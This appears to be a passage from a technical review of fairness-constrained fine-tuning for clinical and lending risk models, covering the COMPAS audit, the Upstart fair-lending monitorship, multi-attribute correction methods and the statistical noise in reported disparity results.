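So they could check the answers, they generated artificial funding decisions and defaults from random forests fitted to a fifth of the applicants. They set the loss limits from the training losses of ordinary linear models. With the estimated risks, FaiRS reduced the disparity while keeping AUROC comparable to the benchmarks. It also had lower disparity than a competing method that reweights the data. They think that method got stuck in a local minimum because its objective, like the Drexel one, is not convex. Testing only on funded applicants made every method's disparity look smaller than it was.

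The experiment is an easier test of their approach than real lending would be. The artificial outcomes depend only on recorded features, which guarantees that the key assumption holds, and they used random forests both to generate the defaults and to estimate them. Only 2.0% of funded loans defaulted, so the forest that generated the artificial defaults probably learned from about 13 real ones.

**The COMPAS audit.** Coston and colleagues' second application shows how much disparity can vary at a tolerance of 1%. COMPAS is a commercial tool that uses up to 137 features to score criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. The researchers used public data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, and considered logistic regressions on only age and number of prior offences, with squared terms. They counted a model as good if its training loss was within 1% of COMPAS's. The table gives the average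 score of Black defendants minus that of white defendants on test data, with standard errors in brackets.

| Defendants compared | Lowest in the set | Highest in the set | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.060 (0.004) | 0.120 (0.007) | 0.194 (0.013) |
| Those who reoffended | 0.049 (0.005) | 0.125 (0.012) | 0.156 (0.016) |
| Those who did not | 0.044 (0.005) | 0.117 (0.009) | 0.174 (0.016) |

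On all three measures, COMPAS has a larger gap than the most unequal model they found in the set. They conclude that COMPAS's disparities are "unjustified", because other models predict about as well with smaller disparities. When reoffenders and non-reoffenders are considered separately, the smallest gap in the set is still 4 to 5 points, so closing it completely would require a tolerance above 1%.

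The −0.060 is hard to reconcile with the rows below it. The overall gap is a weighted average of the gaps among reoffenders and non-reoffenders, plus another term. That term is positive because the data record more reoffending among Black defendants and reoffenders get higher scores. If both of those gaps are at least 0.044 in every good model, the overall gap must be too. Either the minus sign is a misprint or the algorithm missed models that do better on the other two measures. Even if the lowest value were +0.060, COMPAS would still look bad.

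The audit has other limits. COMPAS might not belong to the class of models searched, and the data leave out defendants who stayed in jail. The 1% tolerance is also measured from COMPAS, not from the best model in the class, so the search has more slack if the best model has a lower loss than COMPAS. If that loss were 2% lower, for example, the slack would be about 3% instead of 1%, and by the square-root rule the disparity could change about 1.7 times as much.

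### The cost of errors in use

A hospital can instead start from the number of extra mistakes it would accept. Of every 1,000 patients in the sepsis data, 165 died. A tolerance of 0.02 on the overall TPR therefore allows the model to miss 3.3 more of them. If the hospital would accept only one more, ε should be 1/165, or about 0.006. A missed patient isn't necessarily an extra death, since that depends on what the staff do for patients the model flags.

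Counting only misses ignores any reduction in false alarms. A hospital can use its decision threshold to weigh the two. If scores match true risks, a hospital that flags everyone with a risk of at least one in six is in effect treating one miss as being as bad as five false alarms. With those weights, losing 2 points of TPR in the sepsis data is as bad as adding 16.5 false alarms per 1,000 patients, and a 2-point fall in the FPR prevents 16.7. The two changes roughly cancel out, but a limit on the TPR alone would count only the loss.

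Wang and Yang's addiction model for race and sex is a less balanced case. Per 1,000 encounters, the lower sensitivity adds about 6 missed non-completions, while the higher specificity prevents about 19 false alarms. Leaving fairness aside, the change is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about three times as bad as a false alarm. Lucas and colleagues prioritized sensitivity in this setting, so they might well reject the change.

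The Drexel researchers chose their thresholds from the shape of the curve without weighing these harms against each other, so a hospital would have to decide how to weight them first.

### A measured trade-off curve

If nobody can name an acceptable loss in advance, the developers can fine-tune at several tolerances, plot disparity against performance and choose from the results. This takes little time for a 15-weight logistic regression. For larger models, each point takes a lot of computation, and researchers often report only a few. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares two versions of a model pretrained on many tables, with fairness-penalty weights of 0.7 and 25, to an otherwise identical model without fairness components. Averaged over ten real tasks, both versions became fairer than the model without fairness components very early in training and stayed fairer. The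 version with the heavier penalty had by far the lowest disparity, but its accuracy stayed below that of the other two models. These results show a trade-off, but two settings are too few to locate the weight between 0.7 and 25 at which the accuracy loss starts to grow.

Under the square-root rule, the performance loss follows a parabola as fairness increases. The parabola steepens at a constant rate, so it has no "knee", the point people often look for where further fairness suddenly requires a much larger loss. Any apparent knee depends on how the chart scales its axes. The developers still need to decide how much performance they would give up to reduce disparity by one more point. They should draw the curve on validation data and keep the test data for the model they choose.

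Much software handles the same trade-off by limiting unfairness instead of the loss of performance. Donini, Zafar and colleagues, in *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, search for the settings that perform best within such a limit. AutoGluon's tutorial, also titled *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, calls the limit ε and applies it to the difference in flagging rates. Someone who copies an ε from such a tool into the Drexel method would be using a permitted disparity as a permitted loss of performance.

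### Noise in the measured performance

A tolerance is useful only if the developers can tell whether a model has kept to it. Wang and Yang test on a fifth of the addiction data, which contains about 305 non-completions. At a TPR of 0.81, the standard error is

√(0.81 × 0.19 / 305) ≈ 0.022

so the 95% interval extends about 4.4 points in each direction. A single test set of this size can hardly confirm a limit of 0.01. Wang and Yang repeated each experiment five times with different random initialisations, but if the test patients stay the same, repeats don't reduce this uncertainty.

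Comparing the two models on the same patients makes the estimated difference more precise, as it does with training batches, because patients on whom the models agree add nothing to the difference. If the fair model misses 9 non-completions that the original caught and catches 6 that the original missed, the TPR falls by 3/305, or 0.010, with a standard error of about √15/305 = 0.013. The standard error would be 0.032 if the developers had tested each model on a different 305 patients.

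Even the paired comparison couldn't confirm a limit of 0.01 here. If the two models disagree on 5% of the positives and their measured TPRs are exactly equal, it takes about 1,350 positives to conclude with 95% confidence that the true loss is below 0.01. An unpaired comparison needs about 8,300 for each model. The entire addiction dataset has 1,524 positives, and cross-validation would make nearly all of them available, because each patient gets a score from a model trained on other patients. A limit of 0.02 needs only about 340 positives, slightly more than Wang and Yang's test set has.

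Finding no significant loss of accuracy doesn't show that the loss is below the limit, because with a small test set even a large loss may not be statistically significant. Medical researchers avoid this problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug is nearly as good as the standard one. They fix the acceptable difference beforehand and require the whole confidence interval to lie within it. The same procedure would suit fine-tuning.

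### Business necessity in American law

In the United States, choosing a tolerance has also been a legal question for lenders. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) sets out the doctrine as it stood then. Two statutes, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and the Fair Housing Act, prohibit intentional discrimination. With few exceptions, this rules out using a protected characteristic as an input to a credit model, as the sepsis model does with race. Regulators and courts also applied a doctrine of *disparate impact*, which doesn't require intent and has three steps:

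1. The person bringing the claim shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group.
2. The lender shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need, the *business necessity* that motivated Zafar and colleagues.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that a *less discriminatory alternative* would serve the same need.

Coston and colleagues propose their set of good models as one way to formalise the third step. If the set contains a model with much less disparity, the lender will find it hard to argue that its current model is necessary.

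The law never set a percentage for how close the alternative's performance had to be. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements ECOA, the test was whether the need could "reasonably be achieved as well by means that are less disparate in their impact". Bank examiners looked for an alternative that was "approximately equally effective". Some courts have required "equally effective", and at least one explained that this meant comparable rather than identical. The housing department deliberately left "equally effective" out of its 2013 rule.

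Some lenders set their own limit on performance loss. Relman Colfax describes institutions that reject an alternative model if it lowers KS, the largest difference between TPR and FPR at any threshold, by more than 5%. Some chose this figure because they would keep using a model whose KS fell by up to 5% on later data. An institution that accepts such a drop over time can't easily call it unacceptable in a fairer alternative. A hospital could similarly base its limit on the decline it tolerates before it retrains a model.

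Federal policy on credit has since changed. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 told agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed changes to Regulation B that November and published the final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July. The rule states that ECOA does not authorise disparate-impact claims, and it removes language that, according to the National Consumer Law Center, had been largely unchanged since 1977. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement.

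This doesn't settle the matter for lenders. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the statute. The rule also covers only ECOA, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under a separate statute, the Fair Housing Act, in 2015.

### The dispute over Upstart's lending model

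Upstart uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans for banks and investors. Its model draws on unusual data, including applicants' education. In 2020 two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, objected that this could disadvantage communities of colour. The three parties appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, and its reports are a rare public record of a debate over a specific limit on performance change.

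The monitor found that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants', which under its method triggered a search for alternatives. It searched by dropping different combinations of variables and changing the training settings. It judged performance by Upstart's own confidential error measure, in which lower is better. The current model's average error over five validation splits had a standard error of 10 points. The monitor proposed to treat any alternative whose error was within 10 points of the current model's as good enough.

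It singled out two of the alternatives. Both reduced the disparity for Black applicants, and only Model 4 brought every group the monitor assessed to at least 90%.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in accepted loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Change in their annual rate of return | −0.45 points | −1.27 points |

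The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished. The monitor would not have recommended Model 4, because its error was outside the 10-point range. The profit estimates were calculated as if the current model's predictions were exactly right, so they are biased against any model whose predictions differ.

The monitor reasoned that Upstart had accepted an error up to 10 points higher than average, because it deployed its model knowing that the error might turn out that high. The monitor also tested whether small differences in error last. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans from before December 2018. On held-out loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and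 the alternative did better in two of five subsets. This suggests that small differences may not last, but the evidence is weak because it covers only one quarter and the monitor had used data up to 2021, including the test loans, to decide which variables to drop.

Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations but not this one. The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records an impasse. Upstart argued that its business depends on making the most accurate predictions possible, because the investors who fund its loans are highly sensitive to accuracy. A statement on its website repeats its view that the monitor's approach would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models. Upstart compares two models on the same validation splits, at least 15 times, and tests the difference directly. The monitor replied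 that an alternative almost always does slightly worse on the measure the current model was built to optimise, so lenders will "rarely if ever" adopt a fairer model if any measurable loss rules it out.

Upstart has the better statistical argument. The 10 points describe how much one model's error varies between sets of borrowers, and a difficult set raises the error of both models. Two models' errors can each vary by 10 points while one model is reliably 5 points worse. The monitor's rule also becomes more lenient when there is less evidence. The monitor estimates that using 15 splits instead of five would cut the range to about 5 points, even though the models would be the same. Upstart normally requires an improvement of only 1 point before it replaces a model, so it evidently considers differences much smaller than 10 points worth acting on.

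But Upstart's test can't resolve the monitor's main objection. A paired comparison shows only whether a loss is real, and with enough data even a trivial loss becomes statistically significant. The parties could have agreed on an acceptable increase in error based on its estimated effect on investors, then used Upstart's paired comparison to check whether an alternative stayed within that limit. They would still have had to decide whether approving more Black applicants justified a 3.6% fall in expected profit.

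## Correcting for several attributes

Every patient has both a race and a sex, and the weights that determine a model's race gap also determine its sex gap. When Wang and Yang fine-tuned the addiction model for race alone, the race EOD fell from 0.0513 to 0.0226 but the sex EOD rose from 0.0574 to 0.0607. The same thing happened in the other three cases they tried:

| Model | Addiction, race EOD | Addiction, sex EOD | Sepsis, race EOD | Sepsis, sex EOD |
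|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance-optimised | 0.0513 | 0.0574 | 0.0753 | 0.0351 |
| Fine-tuned for race | 0.0226 | 0.0607 | 0.0215 | 0.0388 |
| Fine-tuned for sex | 0.0596 | 0.0258 | 0.0841 | 0.0143 |

These increases are small. The addiction test set, a fifth of the data, includes about 92 women who didn't complete treatment. Changing the prediction for one of them moves the sex EOD by 0.0054, more than the increase of 0.0033. The largest increase in the table, 0.0088 for race in the sepsis data, is equivalent to changing the prediction for about one non-White patient who died. All four changes are increases, but each pair shares a starting model and test patients, so they are weaker evidence than four separate experiments would be.

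### Harm to the attribute left out

Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*. They applied 11 fairness methods to five datasets and four kinds of model, correcting for one attribute and measuring bias on the other. On average, fairness for the other attribute fell in 57.5% of scenarios, not far above the 50% one would expect if the methods raised or lowered it at random. But the share ranged from 22.5% for one method to 88.3% for another.

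Reject option classification, one of the worst methods, shows how the harm can arise. It changes only predictions near the decision threshold, giving favourable outcomes to the disadvantaged group and unfavourable ones to the advantaged group. Chen and colleagues point out that White women and non-White men are often near the threshold, because each group has one advantaged and one disadvantaged attribute. Correcting for sex then helps White women at the expense of non-White men, which widens the race gap.

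They also found that harm was more common when the two attributes were less positively correlated. This has to be true at the extreme, since correcting one of two identical attributes corrects both. But the correlations in their datasets only ran from −0.07 to 0.10. Something else must matter more, because two healthcare datasets with almost the same correlation had quite different rates of harm (64% to 74% in one, 49% to 52% in the other).

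The choice of method probably affects how much correcting for one attribute changes bias on another. Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, tested seven methods, including two of their own. Two methods that add synthetic records to the training data increased bias on the other attribute by 38% to 110%, depending on the measure. The other five changed it by less than 5% on average. One of those five, FairMask, reduced fairness for the other attribute in half of the scenarios that Chen and colleagues examined. Both findings can hold because increases and decreases can cancel out in an average.

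### Correcting one attribute at a time

Wang and Yang propose two algorithms for handling several attributes. The sequential one needs an order for the attributes and a target EOD for each, written ζ (zeta). For race followed by sex, it works like this:

1. Copy the performance-optimised model's weights and set the limit on overall performance.
2. Take one training step on the race penalty, then measure the race EOD on the training data.
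3. Save the model if its race EOD is no higher than ζ and no higher than that of any model saved so far.
4. Keep going for a fixed number of steps, but stop early if the race EOD climbs back to ζ or above after the algorithm has saved a model.
5. Add a limit on how far the race EOD may now move, and do the same for sex.

Suppose ζ is 0.03 and the race EOD after successive steps is 0.041, 0.028, 0.024 and 0.031. The algorithm saves the second model, replaces it with the third, and stops at the fourth. If a fifth step would have lowered the EOD to 0.015, the algorithm never trains that model. With a ζ of 0.05 it would have continued and saved it, so a looser target can produce a fairer result. A target that training never reaches is worse, because the algorithm then saves no model for that attribute. Wang and Yang don't say what values of ζ they used.

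In the second stage, when the algorithm corrects for sex, it decides whether to save a model based only on the sex EOD, so preserving the earlier gain for race depends entirely on the added limit. That limit has the same form as the one on performance, which as printed gives the optimiser no gradient. It would be safer to save a model only if its race EOD is still below the race target. The printed algorithm also doesn't specify whether the second stage starts from the saved model or the last one trained. It should start from the saved model, since the last one may have just exceeded the target.

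### Correcting all attributes together

The simultaneous algorithm minimises the sum of the race and sex penalties, under the same limit on performance. After each step, it measures both EODs and saves the model if each is within its target and their sum is the lowest so far. It stops if either EOD later exceeds its target.

Because the penalties are squared gaps, the larger gap influences the optimiser most at first. In the sepsis data the race EOD starts at about twice the sex EOD, so the race penalty is probably four or five times as large. The rule for saving models compares the sum of the EODs, so it can select a less balanced model. With both targets at 0.04, it selects a model with EODs of 0.005 and 0.038 over one with 0.022 for both. Developers who want balance could save the model whose larger EOD is smallest.

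### Results for race and sex

Wang and Yang report two different sets of figures for the simultaneous sepsis model. Version A comes from their comparison with other methods, and version B comes from their comparison of the two algorithms.

| Correction | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Race EOD | Sex EOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Addiction** | | | | | |
| None | 0.8640 | 0.8092 | 0.7977 | 0.0513 | 0.0574 |
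| Race, then sex | 0.8607 | 0.8004 | 0.7820 | 0.0250 | 0.0380 |
| Sex, then race | 0.8631 | 0.7917 | 0.7955 | 0.0370 | 0.0290 |
| Simultaneous | 0.8613 | 0.7654 | 0.8199 | 0.0274 | 0.0346 |
| **Sepsis** | | | | | |
| None | 0.7467 | 0.7149 | 0.6712 | 0.0753 | 0.0351 |
| Race, then sex | 0.7353 | 0.7183 | 0.6609 | 0.0281 | 0.0258 |
| Sex, then race | 0.7346 | 0.6981 | 0.6784 | 0.0320 | 0.0208 |
| Simultaneous, version A | 0.7375 | 0.6995 | 0.6632 | 0.0265 | 0.0312 |
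| Simultaneous, version B | 0.7335 | 0.7322 | 0.6452 | 0.0307 | 0.0195 |

All of these models have lower EODs for both attributes than the model they started from, so correcting for both at once seems to avoid the harm to the other attribute when only one is corrected for. AUROC fell by at most 0.0033 on the addiction data and 0.0132 on the sepsis data.

The simultaneous addiction model's 4.4-point loss of sensitivity is by far the largest in the table. Correcting for race and then sex lost less than 1 point, but it added false alarms instead of removing them. The two models' AUROCs are almost the same, so most of this difference probably comes from their decision thresholds. A clinic that cares most about sensitivity could lower the simultaneous model's threshold, but would then have to measure the gaps between groups again.

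Wang and Yang conclude that the attribute corrected first gains most. The addiction data support this in both orders. EOD fell by 51% for race and 34% for sex when race was corrected first, and by 28% for race and 49% for sex when sex was corrected first. On the sepsis data, race had the larger reduction in both orders (63% against 26% with race first, 57% against 41% with sex first), but sex ended with the lower EOD in both. The conclusion therefore holds there only with race first if judged by reduction, and only with sex first if judged by final EOD. On both datasets, each attribute ended with a lower EOD when corrected first than when corrected second, but these differences amount to one or two test patients.

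Some sequential methods give the same result regardless of the order in which they correct for attributes. *EquiPy* (Fernandes Machado, Grondin and colleagues, 2025), for example, adjusts a finished model's scores for one attribute after another to achieve demographic parity.

The claim that simultaneous correction is more balanced is also doubtful. It fits the addiction data, where the reductions were 47% for race and 40% for sex. For sepsis, version B cut the two EODs by 59% and 44%, but version A cut them by 65% and 11%, which is more lopsided than either sequential model. Sensitivity also rose in one version and fell in the other, and Wang and Yang don't explain why the versions differ.

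### When the penalties conflict

A change in one weight can narrow the race gap and widen the sex gap. Adding the two penalties doesn't prevent this, because a step that greatly reduces the larger penalty can still increase the smaller one. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Balancing Fairness and Performance in Healthcare AI*, address the conflict with a method called FairGrad, which trains for accuracy, race and sex together. It computes a separate gradient for each objective and checks whether any two point in opposing directions, meaning that their dot product is negative. If gradient v conflicts with gradient u, FairGrad removes the conflicting part:

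v ← v − (v·u / ‖u‖²) u

In an invented example, a model with two weights has a race gradient of (2, 0) and a sex gradient of (−0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is −1.2, so they conflict. Their sum is (1.4, 0.8), and a small step against it reduces the race penalty but increases the sex penalty. FairGrad changes the gradients to (1.28, 0.96) and (0, 0.8), and a small step against their sum reduces both penalties. With three objectives, FairGrad doesn't guarantee a reduction in all of them, because changing one gradient to remove its conflict with the third can bring back its conflict with the second.

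FairGrad did less well than the simultaneous algorithm on the addiction data, with EODs of 0.0365 for race and 0.0427 for sex and an AUROC of 0.8605. The comparison may not be reliable, because somebody probably carried figures over from one paper to the other. One paper describes a single 80/20 split and the other five-fold cross-validation, yet their figures for the uncorrected addiction model are identical to four decimals. FairGrad's sensitivity and specificity on the sepsis data, 0.6995 and 0.6632, are also exactly those of version A above, although the AUROC and both EODs differ.

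*Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with a penalty on whichever group is worst off. In each batch, the method finds the age, race or sex group whose actual positives have the lowest average score, and the group whose actual negatives have the highest. The penalty pushes those positives to score above negatives, and those negatives to score below positives. On eye scans and chest X-rays, this gave the lowest average disparity of the seven methods compared and reduced AUROC by only 0.006 and 0.007, respectively.

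### Gaps that single attributes hide

A model can have equal rates by race and by sex and still do badly for, say, non-White women. In this invented example, 1,000 patients died, and each cell gives the share that the model flagged:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 280/400 = 0.70 | 320/400 = 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Non-White | 95/100 = 0.95 | 55/100 = 0.55 | 0.75 |
| All | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

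The TPR gap is zero for both race and sex, so the TPR part of the Drexel penalty is also zero. Yet the model correctly predicts 95% of deaths among non-White men and only 55% among non-White women. The low rate for non-White women is offset by the high rate for non-White men in the race comparison and by the slightly high rate for White women in the sex comparison. There are four times as many White patients here, so a 5-point deviation among them is enough to offset a 20-point deviation among non-White patients.

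*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) named the problem and illustrated it with a classifier that flags only Black men and White women, and so flags half of each race and half of each sex. A logistic regression can't produce this pattern from its race and sex weights alone, because it adds one fixed amount for race and another for sex. Other features can still produce it if they are distributed differently among, for example, non-White women.

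The problem also occurs in real data. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), the same researchers trained linear classifiers on four datasets, equalising false positive rates for each attribute separately. They then used an auditing algorithm to search for the subgroup with the worst violation, and often found a substantial one. Their measure multiplies a subgroup's gap in false positive rate by its share of the population. This makes violations easier to estimate, but a very small group can have a very large gap and still count as a small violation.

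Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, object to that weighting and ask when single-attribute measurements are enough. They measure unfairness by the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' rates. If the attributes are independent both in the population and among people who get the same prediction, the worst gap between combined groups is at most the sum of the single-attribute gaps. The example above meets the first condition but not the second. In both racial groups, half of the patients who died are men, but among those flagged, men make up 47% of White patients and 63% of non-White patients. Molina and Loiseau say that real data almost never satisfy both conditions.

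Developers could add a penalty for each combination of attributes, but many groups would soon have too few patients. Ten yes/no attributes define 1,024 groups. Even with just sex and race, a fifth of the sepsis data would contain about 25 non-White women who died, and a fifth of the addiction data about 11 non-Caucasian women who didn't complete treatment, assuming the sex ratio is similar across races. The standard errors of the TPRs for these two groups would be around 9 and 12 percentage points. Wang and Yang report no results for combined groups, and with so few patients the results wouldn't have meant much.

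### The emergency admissions study

In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) used more data to predict which emergency patients would need a hospital bed: 160,016 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and 22,222 to Boston Children's Hospital. For each hospital, they compared models with no correction, with corrections for race, ethnicity and gender separately, and with corrections for combinations such as Asian men. They trained both logistic regressions and tree-based models, and repeated each experiment on 100 random 50/50 splits of the data.

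They tried two kinds of correction, neither of which is fine-tuning for equalised odds:

- Multicalibration adjusts a trained model's scores until, for each group and range of scores, the average predicted risk is within 0.01 of the actual admission rate. It ignores groups below 0.1% of the data.
- A method called FOMO trains the model to reduce the highest false-negative rate (one minus the TPR) in any group, while keeping overall balanced accuracy high. It has no incentive to make the better-off groups worse just to close a gap.

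The table shows the average error across the combined groups.

| Measure | No correction | Separate attributes | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, Beth Israel | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Calibration error, Children's | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |
| False-negative rate, Beth Israel | 0.142 | 0.132 | 0.125 |

Correcting for combinations of attributes worked best, but correcting for the attributes separately achieved between half and four fifths of the improvement. At Boston Children's, correcting for combinations lowered the false-negative rate from 0.108 to 0.102.

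Average AUROC stayed within 0.01 of the uncorrected models at both hospitals. The only visible loss was in the FOMO model at Boston Children's, whose area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.67 to 0.64. This curve plots precision, the share of flagged patients who are true positives, at each level of sensitivity. The loss came at very high thresholds, where the model flags few patients. Above 50% sensitivity, precision was nearly unchanged.

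The p-values make the results for particular groups look more certain than they are, because the 100 splits reuse the same patients. Among non-Hispanic American Indian or Alaska Native boys, the false-negative rate at Boston Children's fell from 0.134 to 0.103 (P = 0.02), but the 95% interval for the 0.103 runs from 0 to 0.293. The hospital's data include only 11 admissions of American Indian or Alaska Native patients of either sex.

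## How much predictive performance is lost, and by whom

The Drexel papers contain seven results for models corrected for one attribute. Chang and colleagues tested the sepsis model with five-fold cross-validation. Lucas and colleagues averaged their results over ten random splits of the addiction data, with a tenth of the encounters in each test set. Wang and Yang used both datasets, but tested on a single fifth of each and trained from five random seeds. The last two columns of the table are in percentage points.

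| Source | Data and attribute | EOD before | EOD after | Change in AUROC | Change in sensitivity | Change in specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Sepsis, race | 0.068 | 0.008 | −0.023 | not given | not given |
| Lucas and colleagues | Addiction, race | 0.0725 | 0.0298 | −0.002 | +0.9 | −5.2 |
| Lucas and colleagues | Addiction, sex | 0.0603 | 0.0282 | −0.003 | −1.2 | −5.1 |
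| Wang and Yang | Addiction, race | 0.0513 | 0.0226 | −0.001 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Wang and Yang | Addiction, sex | 0.0574 | 0.0258 | −0.006 | −2.0 | +1.4 |
| Wang and Yang | Sepsis, race | 0.0753 | 0.0215 | −0.016 | −2.4 | −1.3 |
| Wang and Yang | Sepsis, sex | 0.0351 | 0.0143 | −0.001 | −0.7 | −0.1 |

EOD fell by more than half in every case, and AUROC never fell by more than 0.023. The largest AUROC drop was in the sepsis model, from 0.746 to 0.723, which removed about 9% of its advantage over random guessing. The model's accuracy fell from 0.675 to 0.637, which is 38 more wrong predictions per 1,000 patients. Its TPR gap fell from 7.1 points to 0.2, and its FPR gap fell from 6.4 points to 1.5.

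### False alarms behind a steady AUROC

The addiction models of Lucas and colleagues show how much false alarms can increase while AUROC stays steady. Out of every 1,000 patients who complete treatment, the original model wrongly flags 195 and the race-fair model 247. In a clinic with the same mix of patients as the data, the race-fair model would produce about 45 more false alarms and one more correct flag per 1,000 encounters than the original. The share of flags that are correct would fall from about 40% to 35%. The sex-fair model would produce about 44 more false alarms than the original and miss two more patients per 1,000 encounters.

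Lowering a threshold normally raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Here the models' specificity fell by 5 points but their sensitivity barely rose, so the curve of TPR against FPR must have dropped near the threshold. AUROC averages over the whole curve, so a local drop barely changes it. The disparity penalty acts mostly on patients near the threshold, so a drop there is plausible, though the paper doesn't show the curves.

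The loss printed in that paper contains only the squared gaps and no term for performance, although the phrase "performance constraints" appears in the discussion. If the formula is complete, the copied weights alone kept AUROC within about 0.003 of the original, which is good evidence for weight transfer, but they didn't preserve specificity. Wang and Yang, whose loss does have a performance term, saw no fall in specificity on the same data. This isn't good evidence that the term helped, because they also used a different split and the term, as printed, can't influence training.

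Fine-tuning also makes the weights harder to interpret. Lucas and colleagues compared the features' importance rankings before and after fine-tuning. In the model fine-tuned for fairness by race, days of intensive outpatient treatment and mental health symptoms moved up, while days in the continuing care programme moved down. The researchers suggest that continuing care, as offered, may help marginalised patients less, but the rankings can't support this. The fine-tuning loss rewards equal error rates, not predicting who completes treatment, so a feature can drop in the rankings simply because it widened the gap in error rates.

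### Comparison with adversarial debiasing and reductions

Wang and Yang compared fine-tuning with adversarial debiasing and with the reductions method under an equalised-odds constraint, using logistic regression for all three. Each cell gives the AUROC, with the EOD for the corrected attribute in brackets.

| Data and attribute | No correction | Adversarial | Reductions | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
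| Addiction, race | 0.8640 (0.0513) | 0.8635 (0.0402) | 0.8472 (0.0205) | 0.8633 (0.0226) |
| Addiction, sex | 0.8640 (0.0574) | 0.8602 (0.0392) | 0.8489 (0.0212) | 0.8585 (0.0258) |
| Sepsis, race | 0.7467 (0.0753) | 0.7312 (0.0468) | 0.7185 (0.0212) | 0.7306 (0.0215) |
| Sepsis, sex | 0.7467 (0.0351) | 0.7465 (0.0248) | 0.7232 (0.0141) | 0.7453 (0.0143) |

In all four rows, fine-tuning is nearly as fair as the reductions method, with an EOD within 0.005, and predicts nearly as well as adversarial debiasing, with an AUROC within 0.002.

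The comparison has several weaknesses. Each method appears at only one setting. Adversarial debiasing with a stronger adversary would presumably have closed more of the gap and lost more AUROC, and the reductions method with a looser limit would have done the opposite. Ranking the methods would require tuning all three to the same EOD before comparing their performance. Wang and Yang ran the two competitors with default settings from IBM's AIF360 toolkit, and they mention a default number of "prototypes", which neither method has. They also describe adversarial debiasing as a way to equalise flagging rates. If so, scoring it on equalised odds puts it at a disadvantage.

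AUROC may also understate the performance of the reductions method, which picks a classifier at random for each prediction and so has no natural single score for each patient. But this doesn't fully explain the method's weaker performance. When correcting the addiction model for race, the reductions method lost 2.8 points of sensitivity and 0.9 points of specificity, while fine-tuning lost 1.1 points of sensitivity and gained 0.6 points of specificity.

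The abstract of the original TLFO paper by Wang and colleagues makes the stronger claim that the method "consistently achieves superior fairness" against other in-processing approaches on two datasets. The 2025 results don't support this claim for the reductions method, which has a slightly lower EOD than TLFO in every row.

### How much of the improvement could be chance

Wang and Yang's addiction test set contains about 37 non-Caucasian patients who didn't complete treatment and about 268 Caucasian ones. At a TPR of 0.8, the standard error of the gap between them is

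√(0.8 × 0.2 / 37 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 268) ≈ 0.07

Correcting for race lowered the EOD by 0.029. Even if the whole improvement came from the TPR gap, that gap shrank by less than 0.06, which is smaller than the standard error of either gap.

This is slightly unfair to the method, because both models are tested on the same patients, so some of the noise cancels. But one changed prediction among the 37 moves the EOD by about 0.014, so two could account for the entire improvement. If the two models disagree about three of the 37, the change in that group's TPR has a standard error of √3/37, or 0.047. Fine-tuning's lead over adversarial debiasing on the addiction data, 0.018 in race EOD, could also come from one or two patients. The AUROC differences are more trustworthy, because every patient in the test set contributes to them.

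Repeating the training from five random seeds doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the small test set, because the test patients stay the same. Wang and Yang say they computed standard deviations over the five runs, but their tables omit them. Those standard deviations would measure only the noise in training. Reducing the standard error of the TPR gap to 0.02 would require about 450 non-Caucasian non-completions in the test set, but the entire dataset has 183.

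The 2024 results use more of the data, but the average EODs reported after correcting for race, 0.0298 for addiction and 0.008 for sepsis, are far below what chance alone would produce in a single test set. Even a perfectly fair model would show an EOD of about 0.06 by chance in each of the ten addiction test sets, and about 0.04 in each sepsis fold. Neither paper explains how it combined the test sets. The researchers most likely averaged the rates, or the signed gaps, before taking absolute values. That is a reasonable way to cancel out chance, but it describes the average of several models, and any one of them, including the one a clinic might use, could have a much larger gap.

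All seven results favour fine-tuning, so it probably does shrink the gaps. But the results come from two datasets and share many of the same patients, so they can't show whether fine-tuning removes a third of a typical gap or nearly all of it.

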